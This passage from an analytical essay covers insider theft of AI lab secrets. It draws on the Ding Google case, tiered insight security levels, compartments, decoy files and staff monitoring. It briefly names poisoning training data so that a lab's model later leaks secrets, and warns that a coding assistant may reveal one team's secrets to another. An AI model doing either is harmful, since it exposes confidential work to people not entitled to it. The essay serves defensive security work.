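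Tighter access could have helped too. If Google had blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, Ding would have needed another route, such as photographing his screen. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued many of the documents were available to a wide range of employees and contractors. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to relevant staff, and the jury sided with them. If the defence was even partly right, narrower access would have reduced what he could take. But Ding worked on TPUs and other chips, and he needed some of this information for his job.

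Two days after he resigned, he tried to open a number of internal documents, and Google's access controls blocked him from some of them. Such a refusal is also a useful signal, since someone who has just resigned has little reason to explore files he has never been allowed to read.

Ding's case is only weak evidence about how well detection would work against a trained spy. The judge who acquitted him of espionage called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in that ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but called it a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Whichever description is more accurate, Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems on a stage, which a trained spy would not do.

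Insiders can be prosecuted, so even a late alarm can deter them if the penalty is large enough. Ding faced up to 10 years on each trade-secret count, but the sentencing guideline range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. The restitution is small next to the $5 million to $8 million that he and a business partner had hoped to raise from investors. A conviction can also end a career, and the US has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). But an earlier case at the same company evidently didn't deter him. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski received an 18-month sentence for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project (US Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), and Ding began his uploads less than two years later.

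### Secrets that leave in seconds

If a lab lets out 100 GB a day and a thief can use 0.5 per cent of it unnoticed, a 1-terabyte model takes 2,000 days to steal. Ding's 14,000 pages, at an assumed 100 kilobytes each, take less than three days. A ten-page description of a training method, at about 30 kilobytes, takes five seconds. To make stealing that description take 200 days, the lab would have to reduce the thief's share to 150 bytes a day, about 25 words.

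An insider may not need the network to steal a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Other insights leak when someone glances at a screen. An alarm can't stop such a theft in time, though it might prevent the next one. Detection therefore works better against an insider who collects a hundred secrets over a year than against one who wants a single important idea.

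The two kinds of theft also do different damage. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately. A stolen insight can improve every model they train afterwards, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Some insights are valuable for only a few weeks before rivals work them out, so a lab may just need to keep them secret for that long.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let a lab choose different levels of protection for its weights and its insights. It might aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A lab can't neglect its weights in favour of its insights, however, because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind the model.

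### RAND's five levels for insights

The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights, but six are new. Five of these involve people who talk or watch: drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, disclosures by former employees, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over somebody's shoulder. The sixth is planting data that makes a lab's model leak secrets later.

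Twenty experts contributed to the study through a workshop in May 2025. They treated human spying and careless talk as the main threats, and judged several methods feasible for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting a former employee.

The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the corresponding level for weights. The table divides some of the added measures into hardening and detection, a division the study doesn't make.

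| Level | Hardening added | Detection added |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; macros off by default | Software that watches key computers and the network for intrusions |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks; access by job role; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it | Screening of web look-ups; a protected channel for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices or removable drives; limits on copy-and-paste and screenshots | Monitoring of outgoing data and unusual staff behaviour; spot checks |
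| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; encryption that separates compartments; networks with no outside connection | Deliberate false information to trace leaks; insider surveillance; compulsory holidays, so that stand-ins notice irregularities |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment; no remote work; travel restrictions; government-style clearance | No new monitoring measures |

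Ding's method shows why ISL3 needs both columns. Limits on copy-and-paste make it harder to strip out the details that monitoring relies on, but they hinder engineers, who copy code all day.

At ISL5, as in RAND's levels for weights, most of the extra protection comes from isolation, but ISL5 also requires the lab to isolate its employees from each other. The experts agreed that compartments are the basis for protecting insights, because they limit how many people know a complete secret.

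Sharing a secret with fewer people can greatly reduce the chance that it leaks. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is 63 per cent if 1,000 people know the secret and 4.9 per cent if 50 do. If better monitoring halved each person's chance, these figures would fall to 39 per cent and 2.5 per cent.

| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak in a year | With better monitoring | Gain from monitoring |
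|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 24 points |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 2.4 points |

On this measure, compartments and monitoring are substitutes, because monitoring reduces the risk of a leak by less when fewer people know the secret. But a lab can watch 50 people far more closely than 1,000, and after a leak it has 50 suspects instead of 1,000. If closer monitoring cuts each person's chance of leaking by much more than half, it restores part of the lost gain, though the total gain from monitoring 50 people can never exceed 4.9 points.

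Compartments hinder research, because good ideas often combine work from several areas. AI tools can also undermine compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another team that asks an innocent question. At ISL4 and above, a lab may use only assistants that run on its own systems.

### Files that nobody should open

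Decoys cause almost no false alarms, so a lab can trust their alarms without restricting normal work. It only has to put each decoy where a thief would look and colleagues wouldn't.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy for model weights. Some common model formats can run code when somebody loads the file. NVIDIA's engineers add code that looks up a unique web address, and a server raises an alarm when it receives the look-up. They suggest leaving the decoy in a private storage area under a tempting name. They say decoys are cheap and need almost no maintenance, but they report no tests of how many thieves fall for them.

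This design raises the alarm only when the thief loads the decoy, by which time he may have taken the real model too. If he loads it on a computer with no internet connection, the alarm doesn't sound at all. The technique also depends on file formats that can run hidden code, and NVIDIA itself recommends safer ones. A lab can avoid these problems by raising the alarm as soon as somebody opens or copies the decoy on its own servers. The lab then has to protect its logs, so this version needs some hardening.

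Decoys work best against thieves who have to search. If one file in a hundred is a decoy and a thief opens 100 at random, he has a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one decoy. An insider who knows which file he wants may open only that file. Ding mostly copied documents from systems he used for his work, so he probably would not have opened a decoy placed where colleagues never go, at least until he went exploring after his resignation.

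For documents that people do need, a lab can use false information, which RAND lists at ISL4. The lab gives each group a version with a slightly different harmless detail. If one version turns up at a competitor, the lab knows which group it came from. This method can trace even a secret passed on in conversation, provided the person repeats the detail and the lab hears about it, but it can't get the secret back.

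### What monitoring does to staff

The stricter levels cover much more than files. At ISL4, a lab asks employees to report relationships, restricts their foreign travel and reviews their publications. At ISL5, it may house them on site. Researchers who can easily find another job may leave rather than accept these conditions, and they would take the lab's ideas with them, so monitoring can add to the risk it is meant to reduce. The draft SL5 Standard raises the same concern because it calls for closer monitoring of staff with more access.

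False alarms also do more harm when they concern people. Suppose two of a lab's 2,000 employees are thieves, and a monitoring program flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest staff. It will flag about 20 honest employees and, on average, 1.8 thieves. If investigators use nationality to decide whom to suspect, the burden falls on one group. The US government ended its China Initiative in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups had criticised. At Ding's trial, prosecutors told the jury that wanting to help China succeed was not a crime.

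Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security measures that do great harm to productivity and culture were highly controversial among their experts. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it did such harm, and those who stressed the harm mostly accepted that there was a threat. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the harm in a particular organisation.

A lab can respond to the critics by confining close monitoring to the few people who know its most valuable secrets, which makes compartments useful for privacy as well as security. It can also prefer alarms that collect little about honest staff, such as decoys. And it can protect employees who report misconduct, as RAND recommends from ISL2, so they needn't fear that security staff will use the logs to find out who complained. Even with these measures, people inside the top compartments still bear the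 burden of both the strictest barriers and the closest monitoring.

### Testing an insider programme

Google has the logs of a real theft and now knows how it happened, so it could test a new monitoring program on its records from 2022 and 2023. It would not tell the program's developers whom to look for, and would note when the program first flags Ding and how many honest colleagues it has flagged by then. A program that flags him in May 2022 but also flags 500 other people would be of little use. This is only one case, though, and a program that catches Ding may miss someone who works differently.

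A lab could also run live tests by asking trusted employees in several teams to take planted files over months, using only their normal access. Some would copy everything in one afternoon, while others would take a page a week or photograph a screen. The lab could give some teams narrower access, some better monitoring and some both, then count how many planted files got out before anyone intervened. It should also compare resignations, rejected job offers and project delays across the teams, so that it measures the drawbacks of each change as well as the benefits.

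Secrets that people pass on in conversation need a different test. The lab could invent a research project, brief a few teams on it and have outsiders posing as recruiters or conference organisers ask about it. It would record how many employees gave something away and how many reported the approach. The lab should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, but not when, because deceiving them without warning may reduce the trust that makes them report real approaches.
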